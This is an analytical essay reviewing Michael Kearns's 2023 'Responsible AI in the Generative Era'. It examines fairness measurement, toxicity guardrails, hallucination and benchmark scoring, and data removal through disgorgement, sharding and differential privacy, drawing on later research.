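# Michael Kearns's "Responsible AI in the Generative Era" (Amazon Science, 2023)

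## The 2023 essay and its argument about fairness

*Responsible AI in the generative era* is a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Michael Kearns on the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images and code on request. The essay is about responsible AI, the field and company practice that deals with fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and similar properties of AI systems. Kearns argues that fairness and privacy are harder to ensure when a system can write almost anything than when it makes one kind of prediction. He also surveys problems that older systems did not have and proposes remedies for most of them.

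Kearns's background is in learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data and what resources they need to do so. According to a profile on Amazon Science, Amazon's research site, he joined the University of Pennsylvania in 2002 and became an Amazon Scholar, an academic who works with the company while holding a university post, in June 2020. He and his colleague Aaron Roth wrote *The Ethical Algorithm*, a book about designing algorithms that embed norms such as fairness and privacy in their code. This approach starts by defining the norm mathematically. Kearns had spent years working with exact definitions of fairness before he wrote the essay, in which he concedes that generative AI makes them much harder to find. He also wrote it while working with Amazon, which has a stake in the technology.

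The essay appeared on Amazon Science between February and early June 2023. Kearns mentions a Wikipedia entry that dates from February "of this year". Holly Wojcik announced the essay on Penn's engineering site on 5 June, in *Michael Kearns Discusses “Responsible AI in the Generative Era” at Amazon Science* (2023).

Kearns explains how large language models (LLMs) work with a thought experiment in which a crowd supplies the next word of the fragment "Once upon a time, there was a great". Some people will offer "wizard", others "queen" or "monster", and hardly anyone "apricot" or "fork". With enough answers, their frequencies give a probability distribution over next words. Drawing a word at random from this distribution, adding it to the fragment and polling the crowd again, many times over, produces a story. Starting over produces a different one. An LLM replaces the crowd with a model trained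 on large amounts of text, which writes by repeatedly choosing a next word from a probability distribution. The model can also generalise. It may write "a great storm" even if that phrase never occurred in its training text, because the text contained "tremendous storm" and the model learned that "great" and "tremendous" have similar meanings.

A single story about a male doctor doesn't show whether a model is fair, because the model's output is random and the next attempt may feature a woman. Any bias is in the distribution of completions, so an auditor has to sample many of them to detect it.

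Kearns treats fairness, privacy and the explanation of a model's outputs as established concerns that generative models make harder to address. He says generative models also raise new problems that narrow predictive models do not: toxicity (offensive or disturbing content), hallucination (plausible but verifiably false statements by a model), intellectual property, cheating and the disruption of work. This distinction is slightly overstated for the disruption of work, since much narrower software has been changing office work for decades. It is also the only concern for which he offers no technical defence. He expects a new division of labour between people and machines, and perhaps some new occupations.

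### The lending model

The argument about fairness is the most developed part of the essay. Kearns does not number its steps, but they run as follows:

1. A narrow task permits a precise definition of fairness.
2. With a precise definition, one can audit a model and enforce the definition in training.
3. Open-ended output, meaning content of no fixed form that varies between tries, serves no single task.
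4. So defining, measuring and enforcing fairness all become harder.

This argument has a gap. Even if a narrow task is enough for a good definition of fairness, it may not be necessary, and some other definition might suit a general-purpose model. Kearns fills the gap with examples.

His narrow task is consumer lending. A lender has records of past loans, each with the applicant's work history, income, savings, credit score and education, and with the outcome, repaid or defaulted. From these it trains a model that predicts whether a new applicant will repay. Fairness here usually means the absence of demographic bias, and Kearns offers two ways to make that exact. The lender can ask for roughly equal error rates among men and women. Or it can look only at the false-rejection rate, the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model wrongly predicts will default:

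false-rejection rate for group g = P(predicted default | would repay, group g)

Suppose that 1,000 creditworthy men and 1,000 creditworthy women apply, and the model rejects 80 of the men (8%) and 120 of the women (12%). Kearns suggests a tolerance of one percentage point as an example, so this four-point gap fails the audit.

Ordinary training searches for the model with the lowest overall error. The constraint limits that search to models whose two rates are within a percentage point of each other. One common method adds a penalty that grows with the gap, and raises the penalty until the gap is small enough. In the example, the model could meet the constraint by rejecting only 90 creditworthy women or by rejecting 110 creditworthy men, and training favors whichever gives the lower overall error. Approving more women will usually mean approving some who later default, so fairness reduces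 accuracy. Kearns told Amazon Science in 2020 that such trade-offs are unavoidable.

Even in lending, fairness is hard to measure, because a lender learns who repays only from the loans it grants. Its records don't show which rejected applicants would have repaid, so an auditor must estimate their number indirectly. The lender must also choose a definition of fairness. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, cite earlier proofs that several popular group measures, such as those based on false positives and false negatives, cannot all be satisfied at once in realistic conditions, even approximately. But a lender makes this choice once, for one decision, and can then check the result.

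Patro, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems*, later drew the same contrast using what they call degrees of freedom in output, the number of values that can vary independently in the response to a given input. A classifier has a fixed number, while a system that writes free text has no fixed limit. This gives more precise terms for Kearns's third step but does not test whether fairness fails to carry over. His language-model examples are more useful for that.

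### Dr. Hanson, the nurse and the WNBA player

Kearns first applies the approach to fairness used in lending to text generation. Given the prompt "Dr. Hanson studied the patient's chart carefully, and then", a fair model might continue with "he" and "she" about equally often, to avoid perpetuating the stereotype that doctors are male. The approach works for this one prompt because an auditor can generate 1,000 completions, count the pronouns, and estimate the split to within a few percentage points.

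Nurses, firefighters, accountants, pilots, carpenters, attorneys and professors also each need their own test, and Kearns expects the work to become unwieldy. The amount of work is a weak objection on its own, since a computer can run the tests.

The next two cases are stronger objections to using male and female pronouns equally often. If the prompt describes Dr. Hanson as having a beard, "he" is the natural continuation and an even split would look odd. If the prompt mentions a player in the Women's National Basketball Association (WNBA), using male pronouns half the time would be wrong. So the rule needs exceptions, which depend on the rest of the text and on facts about the world. A lending model has a fixed list of inputs, so its designers can decide in advance which of them may matter, but nobody can do this for every possible prompt.

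Kearns's last case is a hypothetical model whose tone is very slightly more negative when it writes about women than about men, in its choice of words or its level of enthusiasm. Most people would call that unfair, so fairness is fairly easy to define here, but the difference is hard to detect. In 2023, sentiment analysis, the automatic grading of text as positive or negative, dealt with much coarser distinctions, such as good and bad news about a company.

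### What share of characters should be women?

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, ask what would justify an even gender split, which looks like the neutral choice for Dr. Hanson. They prompted six leading models, 30 times each, to create "a CEO in the United States". Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, whereas the stereotype that worried Kearns in 2023 would have favored men.

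Whether this is a fault, and how large, depends on the benchmark. Women are 33.0% of American chief executives and 49.8% of American residents, and an even split would be 50%. These models exceed all three figures. A model that wrote women 40% of the time would have too many by the first figure and too few by the other two, and more sampling could not settle which figure to use.

Zheng and colleagues argue that an evaluator must defend four decisions before treating any number as a target: what the outputs distribute and for what use, whose representation matters, how much weight each person or category gets, and which data to use. They choose the resident population and weight every person equally. They reject the workforce figure as a default because it partly reflects barriers to entry and promotion, but they would accept it for a user who wants a realistic picture of the workforce.

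Gender happens to hide how much rides on this, because the population share and the even split nearly coincide. For religion they come far apart. Equal shares for every faith would give a tiny one as many characters as the majority's, and splitting one category in two would raise its total. The team collected 51,840 outputs covering 12 places and six roles, and compared the mix of race, religion and sexual orientation with the population, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The six models scored between 0.508 and 0.606. Replacing the population target with equal shares, while leaving every output untouched, moved the individual comparisons by 0.279 to 0.355 on average. That is more than half the size of the divergence itself. (The prompts behind these figures required the model to state each character's attributes, so they do not show what models volunteer unasked.)

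This is the best support Kearns's argument has received. It is hard to say what result his pronoun test should give, even though the test is easy to run.

### When equal treatment is the mistake

The WNBA problem appeared in a real product within a year. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse and mixed-gender images of soldiers and politicians from historical settings in which almost all of them were men of European descent. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) saw the episode as a symptom of the idea that any difference in how a model treats groups is a defect. They found that 32 of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed for language models rested on this idea.

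They built eight tests of the opposite skill. Each has 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for distinguishing between two groups and half for treating them alike. Four tests are factual, and cover matters such as American law on when an employer may take religion into account. The other four rest on a stated value, for instance that an assumption which fits a stereotype does more harm than one which does not. Two scores summarise the answers. Difference awareness is the share of the 1,000 "distinguish" questions on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness sets those correct answers against the occasions when the model singled out a group for no good reason:

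contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + unwarranted distinctions)

A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 (1,000/2,000) on contextual awareness. Random guessing scores a third on both.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that looked fairest on established benchmarks, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 there but seldom above 0.75 on the new tests. Models with more general knowledge did better on contextual awareness but no better on difference awareness. Telling three of the larger models to be unbiased, using four different prompts, lowered their difference awareness in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that they were not after being told to be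 unbiased.

Researchers now disagree about why models fail here. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suspect that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier judgement. They had ten models decide whether the situation called for a distinction before answering. On the four value-based tests, this method gave the best difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, compared with several other ways of prompting. That score alone is not conclusive, because a model can raise it by drawing distinctions everywhere. Zhang and colleagues also report that giving a model the correct first-stage decision did not always improve its final answer. Still, the result suggests that part of the failure comes from how people prompt the models, which is much easier to fix than missing knowledge.

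So researchers can measure the WNBA case, at least in multiple-choice form, by writing questions with enough context to have an answer. Wang and colleagues left out prompts like the Dr. Hanson one, which don't indicate whether the text should reflect the world as it is or as it should be, because they consider such prompts too underspecified to score. They would rather give users a choice in these cases, as a translation program does when it offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a gender-neutral Turkish sentence.

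### Tone, and the trouble with scores

Measuring tone has become more practical since 2023. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the wording of a model's justifications into five features, including length, sentiment and hedging, and assigns each an automatic measure, so that researchers can compare how models explain their decisions about different groups. These measures cover explanations of decisions, not everything a model might write about a woman, but the general method is simple. Researchers change only the name or pronoun in a prompt, generate many texts, and compare averages. Whether they can detect small differences then depends on the number of texts. They may still miss subtler ones. Patro and colleagues give the invented example of a summary that adds "as expected" to a remark about one contestant's chances, which slants the text without using any negative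 words.

A less expected problem is that scores on fairness benchmarks can depend heavily on how the questions are laid out. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models questions from two fairness benchmarks, one of them Wang and colleagues'. They varied only the layout, using 11 ways of presenting the answer choices and two orders for the answer and its rationale, and ran each of the 22 combinations five times. For a typical model and topic, layout accounted for about 90% of the variation in difference awareness and 85% in contextual awareness, where chance alone would give about 19%.

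Within each model and topic, only layout and chance could vary, so those percentages show that layout had a much larger effect than chance, but not that it had a much larger effect than real differences between models. The rankings are more worrying, because on some topics a model could move from the top of the table to the bottom when only the layout changed. On the older benchmark, one model's measured bias reversed direction. This makes it hard to put much weight on any single score, including those of Wang and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues.

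Tang and colleagues propose watching models in conversation instead. They assign one participant an identity and record how readily it and its partner each give up their positions. Across 8 million transcripts, they find patterns that are stable for each model and carry over between benchmarks. This method is closer to the open-ended use Kearns had in mind, though it captures only one kind of unequal treatment. The field as a whole has moved less in this direction. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Responsible?*, reviewed research from November 2022 to December 2025 and found many benchmarks for bias, most of them static and tied to single tasks.

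### Is the difficulty one of principle?

Anthis and colleagues take the strongest position, arguing that none of the formal definitions of fairness developed for narrow systems can certify a general-purpose language model. Hiding the sensitive attribute, as a lender might by deleting the gender column, fails because language is full of such attributes. For example, a sentence about why Alice found South America easy to travel in loses its point without the word "Portugal". Equal error rates across groups have to be computed over a particular population, which a model that people use everywhere for everything doesn't have. Removing gender from the model's internal representations might suit lending, but medical uses need that information. And when one model's output feeds another, the combined system can be unfair even if each model is fair.

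The title overstates what the paper shows. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, and that the claims might not hold for a new framework designed for general-purpose systems. They do make it plausible that no existing definition of fairness covers all uses of one model at once, and Kearns needs this point to close the gap in his argument.

Later evidence suggests that Kearns treated two different problems as one. The first is measurement, such as counting pronouns across hundreds of occupations or detecting small shifts in tone. Cheap text generation and automatic scoring have made this easier, although the benchmarks remain fragile. The second is a problem of principle. What share of doctors in generated text should be female depends on what the text is for, which data can't settle. Lenders face a similar question when they choose between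 equal error rates and equal false-rejection rates, but they can answer it once, while for a general-purpose model the question arises again with every prompt. Kearns suggests fixing the model's use in advance, and Anthis and colleagues reach the same conclusion. This makes the problem more like lending, but it doesn't cover someone who types half a sentence about Dr. Hanson without giving a purpose.

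## Offensive and false output

Toxicity and hallucination, two of the new problems Kearns lists, are difficult for different reasons. People disagree about which content is toxic, whereas a hallucination is verifiably false by definition, so a checker with good enough records can confirm whether a claim is one.

Kearns asks whether a system should suppress a quotation that would offend on its own but is clearly marked as a quotation, or a clearly labelled opinion that offends some users and not others. He leaves both questions open, and adds that the line between restricting toxic content and censorship may vary with context and culture. He also mentions offensive content that contains no inflammatory words. Software has trouble detecting an indirect insult, even though readers may well agree that it is offensive, and has similar trouble with a slightly cooler tone towards women.

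The definition of hallucination is also imprecise in places. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses a framework with no notion of truth, in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) count a biography with a single falsehood as an error, but concede that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for long answers. For a short factual question, though, an evaluator can write an answer key that nearly everyone accepts, which nobody can do for offensiveness.

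### Cleaning the training data

Kearns first suggests curating the training data to reduce toxicity. If the data contain no offensive or biased words or phrases, he reasons, a model "simply won't be able to generate them". This requires developers to identify the phrases in advance and be certain that no context would ever call for them. The second requirement is very hard to meet, because a history of segregation may need to quote a slur, and so may advice to someone who has received abusive messages.

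Even with both conditions met, the claim is wrong about phrases, as Kearns's own "great storm" example shows. A model that can write "great storm" without having seen those words together can also write an insult that appears nowhere in its data. The insult needn't contain an offensive word. For example, every word in "Women are too emotional to be judges" will appear in any large collection of text.

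The claim is closer to the truth for single words, but LLMs read and write tokens, which are often fragments of words. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which is split into D, EEP, SEE and K. A model can therefore assemble a word that never appeared in its training data, or copy one from the user's prompt. Curation can still make offensive output rarer, which supports Kearns's more modest statement that it "can provide some improvements".

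### Guardrail models

For broader notions of toxicity, Kearns recommends guardrail models, separate models that detect and filter unwanted content. Building one involves four steps:

1. People read sample texts and label the type and degree of toxicity or bias in each.
2. Developers train a model on these labels until it can score texts that nobody has labelled.
3. They choose a score above which the system will block a text.
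4. They apply the filter to the training data, to users' prompts and to the generative model's outputs.

A guardrail model makes one narrow prediction, so it is much easier to audit than the LLM it guards. It can err by blocking acceptable text or by letting offensive text through, and moving the cut-off score reduces one error but increases the other. Because most text is harmless, even a filter with a low rate of wrongful blocking can block more harmless text than offensive text. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs are offensive, and that a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It then blocks 95 offensive outputs and 198 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the outputs it blocks are harmless.

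An auditor could compare how often a filter wrongly blocks text across dialects or religions, just as a lender compares false-rejection rates for men and women. But toxicity labels are judgements, not facts like a lender's records of who repaid. If the labellers thought offensive quotations should be removed, the filter will remove them and still score well on accuracy, which is measured against those labels.

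Kearns thinks it is generally easier to control a model's outputs than to curate its training data and prompts, because developers want these models to handle such a wide range of tasks. This seems right, since someone curating data has to guess which passages future tasks will need, while an output filter checks one finished text and can take the prompt into account. But filtering doesn't change the model, so anyone who can run it without the filter gets whatever it produces.

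Amazon later went beyond filtering by training its Nova family of generative models to respond acceptably, a remedy missing from Kearns's list. Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI* covers this training along with guardrails and testing. Amazon used supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of responses people rate highly. Some of the staff had worked on such problems before. According to Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI*, Rahul Gupta, who leads responsible AI in Amazon's artificial general intelligence organisation, and researchers on his team came from the group behind the Alexa voice assistant. Judging the resulting filters would require independent figures for both unacceptable content let through and acceptable content blocked, since a filter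 can eliminate one of these errors by blocking everything or nothing.

### Why models invent papers

Kearns explains hallucination with the prompt "Tell me about some papers by Michael Kearns". An LLM of 2023 responded by drawing words from the distribution associated with his name, without looking anything up, so it produced realistic titles for machine learning articles that do not exist, perhaps with plausible coauthors. When asked for financial news, it likewise invented stories in the vocabulary of finance. The same process lets an LLM write fairy tales, where invention is welcome.

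Chatbots were still making the kind of error in this example two years later. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. All three gave the wrong title and year, and two also named the wrong university.

But next-word sampling explains less than it seems to. Kalai and colleagues (three at OpenAI, one at Georgia Tech) argue that errors arise from fitting a model to the distribution of text, whether or not the model writes one word at a time. Their argument comes from learning theory, Kearns's field, and they cite a textbook he co-wrote in 1994.

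They imagine a test that mixes valid statements with random errors in equal numbers and asks which are which. A language model can take this test if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that does badly will also generate falsehoods:

rate of false output ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − two corrections

One correction is small when there are far more possible wrong statements than right ones, and the other is small when the model is well calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match actual frequencies. Ordinary training on text encourages this calibration.

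Birthdays are a clear example because no pattern predicts them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training, even if every date in the data is correct. The share of facts that appear only once gives an estimate of how much is missing from the data, a result that goes back to Alan Turing.

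Kearns has since tested this relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025). He and Miao trained very simple models on facts about films. The share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%. They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, repeating some examples to make the models overconfident about facts they had already learned. In one model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%.

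That result may not carry over to current chatbots. It came from T5-Small, which uses separate components to read and to write. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of most chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. The method also conflicts with the 2023 essay, in which Kearns recommends limiting how often any item appears in the training data so that models copy less.

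In principle, later training can teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist after this training because of how benchmarks are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. If a model has 60% confidence in an answer, giving it has an expected score of 0.6 points, while abstaining scores zero. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score at any confidence above zero.

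They propose that each question include a confidence target t, and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so a model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points from answering and should abstain. Answering raises its expected score only if it is more than 90% sure.

This explanation is a bit convenient for OpenAI, since it puts much of the blame on public benchmarks. A developer can train a model to abstain and accept the lower scores.

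### Turning creativity off

Kearns writes that the LLMs of 2023 gave users no way to choose between "creativity on" and "creativity off". Developers did have a setting called temperature, which sounds like such a switch. Before the model draws its next word, the software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

If three candidate words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then at a temperature of 0.5 the software squares them to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. It then divides each by their total, 0.46, so the new probabilities are about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the most likely word almost every time.

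Lowering the temperature makes the output more predictable, which helps only if the most likely word is right. If it is, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the chance of a wrong word from 40% to 22%. If the most likely word is the name of a coauthor who never worked with Kearns, the chance of that error rises from 60% to 78%. At a temperature near zero, the model might list the same invented papers on every attempt. Lower temperatures also exaggerate bias. At 0.5, a 60–40 split between "he" and "she" becomes about 69–31.

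Kearns overlooked a setting that controls randomness, but he was right that users could not stop a model from making things up. For factual questions, they need a model that declines to answer when it lacks the information.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they fail to decline. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its test, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models get no documents or search tools. Their instructions are to answer only if confident, and to prefer abstaining to a wrong answer. A separate model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the company then calculates:

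hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a question set revised in October 2026, lists rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

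The last figure does not mean that 59% of Astra's answers are false. Artificial Analysis also gives Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Combined with Carbon's 11% rate, this implies that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. A model with the same knowledge and Astra's tendency to guess would get about 24% wrong, roughly five times as many.

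All of these models write by sampling one token at a time, so Kearns's account of hallucination can't explain the gap between them. The gap more likely comes from differences in how their developers trained them, which means that a high rate of guessing is avoidable.

Rates were generally high a year earlier. Jackson and colleagues reported 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4 in late 2025. Only three of the 36 models they tested gave more correct answers than incorrect ones, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI had brought the rate down from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra. The October revision removed questions that had become too easy, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% doesn't mean the model is a step back.

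The scoring reform that Kalai and colleagues want has begun, but it counts for little in the company's overall index of model ability. The test's net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 10% of the index on accuracy on this test and 5% on not hallucinating. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second on the index despite its hallucination rate of 59%. Kalai and colleagues had warned that separate hallucination tests would have little effect while the main benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

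### Warnings, retrieval and tracing

Kearns would first address false output by teaching users how generative AI works and by making disclaimers clearer and more frequent. Court cases suggest that this has limits. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that a public tracker had identified 1,598 American court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, sanctions exceeded $110,000 after attorneys submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

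The 4.2% in Voss's headline conflicts with the 11% that Artificial Analysis lists for the same model. Wider use of AI or a more thorough tracker could account for part of the increase, but lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file, and many evidently did not. A general disclaimer covers true and false answers alike, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. A model that answers "I don't know" to the particular questions it can't answer reliably is more helpful.

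To address invented citations, Kearns suggests retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches an outside collection of documents, adds the relevant passages to the prompt, and has the model write its answer from them. This suits citations well because a database of real papers can show whether a title exists. Checking whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it is harder, because a person or a program has to read the paper.

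Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucinations, but point out that scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds no answer. Searching also does not help with miscounting. DeepSeek-V3, for example, answered two or three in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Jackson and colleagues add that a model needs some knowledge of its own to search well, for instance to recognise an acronym in the question.

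Models can also make false statements when they have the right documents, and at least one benchmark now penalises this heavily. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work that checks everything a model produces against the task's source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since the penalty is part of a test of ordinary professional work.

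Kearns also mentions "nascent but intriguing" methods for tracing an output to particular training data, so that users can assess the sources. Tracing would help most when a model repeats an error from its data, because the user could see that the claim came from, say, an unreliable website. Tracing is less promising for an invented paper, which has no source. If Kearns is right about where such titles come from, tracing one would lead to real articles on similar subjects, which a careless reader might take as confirmation. The lack of a close match could be a warning, but a true sentence in new wording might not have one either.

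## Copied text, imitated style and proof of authorship

Unlike an invented citation, copied output has a source in the training data, and its creator may object. Kearns's examples range from copies that anyone would recognise to a picture that is hard to call a copy at all, and his remedies work much better on the obvious copies.

### What a similarity filter can catch

Kearns explains that even a lending model can leak private data. If it reports 100% confidence that an applicant will default, that application and its outcome were probably in the training data. LLMs can leak data more directly by writing out someone's details, and early ones sometimes reproduced passages of text or code word for word. A programmer who asks for help with a subroutine may also get code from the training data with only the variable names changed. In another of Kearns's examples, a painting of a skateboarding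 cat could imitate Andy Warhol's style without copying any particular picture.

One of his defences is a filter that compares each output with protected content and suppresses or replaces it if the two are too similar. Verbatim text is the easy case, since software can search for any long run of words that also appears in a protected document. Renamed variables defeat that search but not a slightly better one. If the filter swaps every variable name for a placeholder, "total = price × quantity" and "sum = cost × n" both become "v1 = v2 × v3", and they match. (So would thousands of unrelated programs, so the filter should ignore very short passages.)

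Private data is harder to filter. A filter can block a known phone number, but its operator has to keep some record of the number to recognise it. A filter also can't catch private information that the model infers. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who gives a model someone's address and demographic details. The model combines these with patterns from similar people and reveals something sensitive about the person's health, though the output may not match any record in the training data.

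The Warhol cat would pass any filter that looks for copied pictures. In *AI Model Disgorgement*, Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023) describe measuring the distance between two images by comparing their pixels, low-level features that mimic the early stages of human vision, or a learned representation of what the images mean, such as one trained to match pictures with captions. Only the learned representation has much chance of detecting a style. Someone has to choose the measure and the cut-off, and a choice that treats loosely similar images as too close would give an owner control over other people's work. For example, a service's images might fall within the forbidden distance of a vendor's collection even though the service's model had never processed that collection.

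Copyright law sets no fixed cut-off between imitating a style and copying a work. American courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar" in expression, and Bogen and colleagues point out that no formula captures this test. Copying a colour scheme, for example, may be a problem with one work but not with another.

### Taking data out of a model

A filter leaves the model as it was. Model disgorgement is more ambitious: it means removing from a trained model both improperly used data and the effects of that data. Kearns gives it a short passage in the essay, but he had already covered it at length in the April 2023 paper with Achille and two other Amazon colleagues. They sort the methods by when developers must act and by whether the result is certain or only probable:

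| Method | When developers act | What they do | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | After a problem arises | Train a new model without the data | Certain |
| Unlearning | After a problem arises | Adjust the model to cancel the data's estimated influence | Probabilistic |
| Compartmentalisation (sharding) | Before training, to make later removal cheap | Train separate submodels on separate portions of the data | Certain |
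| Dataset emulation | Before training, to avoid later removal | Train the final model on synthetic substitutes | Certain |
| Differential privacy | During training, to avoid later removal | Add noise that limits the effect of each item | Probabilistic |

Retraining a model with hundreds of billions of parameters after every complaint would cost far too much, and the new model may behave differently enough to break software that relies on the old one. Unlearning avoids retraining by estimating how much the unwanted items influenced the model and then reversing that influence, but Achille and colleagues say the usual estimates fail in large neural networks. Estimating the influence becomes easier if developers first train the model on a "safe core" of data that nobody will ask them to remove, then use the riskier data only to make a small adjustment.

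In dataset emulation, developers train a generator on the original images and have it produce new ones that keep the general patterns but differ from the originals as much as possible. They then train the final model only on the new images. Achille and colleagues tried this with pictures of flowers. A classifier trained on the emulated images reached 52% accuracy, against 96% for one trained on the originals. They attribute the gap to subtle artefacts in the synthetic images and conclude that the method was not yet a workable substitute for real training data.

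The word "certain" also seems too strong for its guarantee. Developers can check that no emulated image is within a chosen distance of an original, but the originals still shaped the generator and, through it, the final model.

### Sharding in numbers

Sharding takes the least computation of any method that removes a document's influence with certainty. Suppose a developer divides the training data into 100 equal shards, trains a submodel on each, and combines the submodels' outputs. To remove one document, the developer retrains only the submodel that used it, or about 1% of the system.

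The saving shrinks when the unwanted documents are scattered. If 30 documents fall into the shards at random, the expected number of affected shards is

100 × (1 − 0.99³⁰) ≈ 26

so the developer has to retrain about a quarter of the system. With 300 documents the figure is about 95 shards, which is nearly the same as starting again. A popular text may cause this trouble by itself, because copies and long quotations of it can turn up in many shards.

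Putting everything from one source into a single shard solves the problem, since the developer can then drop that submodel with almost no effort. But a submodel trained only on one newspaper, for example, will be narrow and biased. Shards need varied data to produce good submodels, which means spreading the material that someone may later want removed across several shards.

Small shards also reduce accuracy because each submodel learns from less data, and the system gets slower as the number of submodels grows. Achille and colleagues reproduce results from seven image-classification tasks in which compartmentalisation cut the computation needed for removal to as little as 0.3% of that for full retraining, but produced more errors than a model trained on all the data together. Bogen and colleagues note that such methods remain hard to use for generative models, and that developers cannot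 apply them to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

### Differential privacy and the artist with 50 works

Differential privacy tries to make removal unnecessary by training with added noise, so that any single item of data provably has little effect on the outputs. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one item, and let M be the randomised training procedure. M is differentially private, with parameter ε, if for every set S of possible results

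P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S]

A smaller ε gives more protection but usually requires more noise, which lowers the quality of the output. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.11, so including one particular work can raise the probability of any result by at most 11%. An observer who knows both datasets might try to tell from the finished model whether the developer used the work. With a 5% false alarm rate, the observer would detect real use at most about 5.5% of the time, barely better than the 5% expected from guessing.

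An artist with 50 works in the data gets much less protection. The bound applies once for each work, so the factor becomes e^(50 × 0.1) = e⁵, or about 148. Multiplying 5% by 148 gives more than 100%, so the bound no longer limits the observer's success. The model may still have learned little from the artist, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

Achille and colleagues are inconsistent about differential privacy. They introduce it with the example of removing "all the works of a particular artist", and only later concede that the guarantee can become "vacuous" for groups. A developer could restore the guarantee for 50 works by setting ε to 0.002, but this would add a lot of noise. The developer could instead treat each artist's whole output as one item, but would then have to know before training who made each work, and it may be unclear whether a photograph belongs with its photographer or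 with the person in it.

Neither option protects a style. Differential privacy suppresses details unique to one item but preserves features that many items share, including a widely imitated style, so a model could learn to paint like Warhol from his imitators' work.

The noise also harms the model most where data are scarce. If only a few documents represent a small population, ordinary training lets them strongly affect how the model handles that population, but differential privacy prevents this. Achille and colleagues acknowledge the risk to fairness.

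### Mickey Mouse without the cartoons

All these methods target the model, but most people who complain about copying do so because of an output they have seen. Kearns's essay conflates the two, describing disgorgement as reducing or removing protected content "or its effects on generative outputs". Bogen and colleagues object that removing data from a model and suppressing similar output are different goals, and that achieving the first doesn't guarantee the second.

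Developers trained the image generator CommonCanvas only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training data contain no unlicensed copies of Disney's cartoons, yet the model can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because people had shared their own photographs of the character from places such as Disney World. Removing more data would help, but it's hard to say where to stop. To stop a model from drawing Spiderman, a developer might end up removing comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue from the training data.

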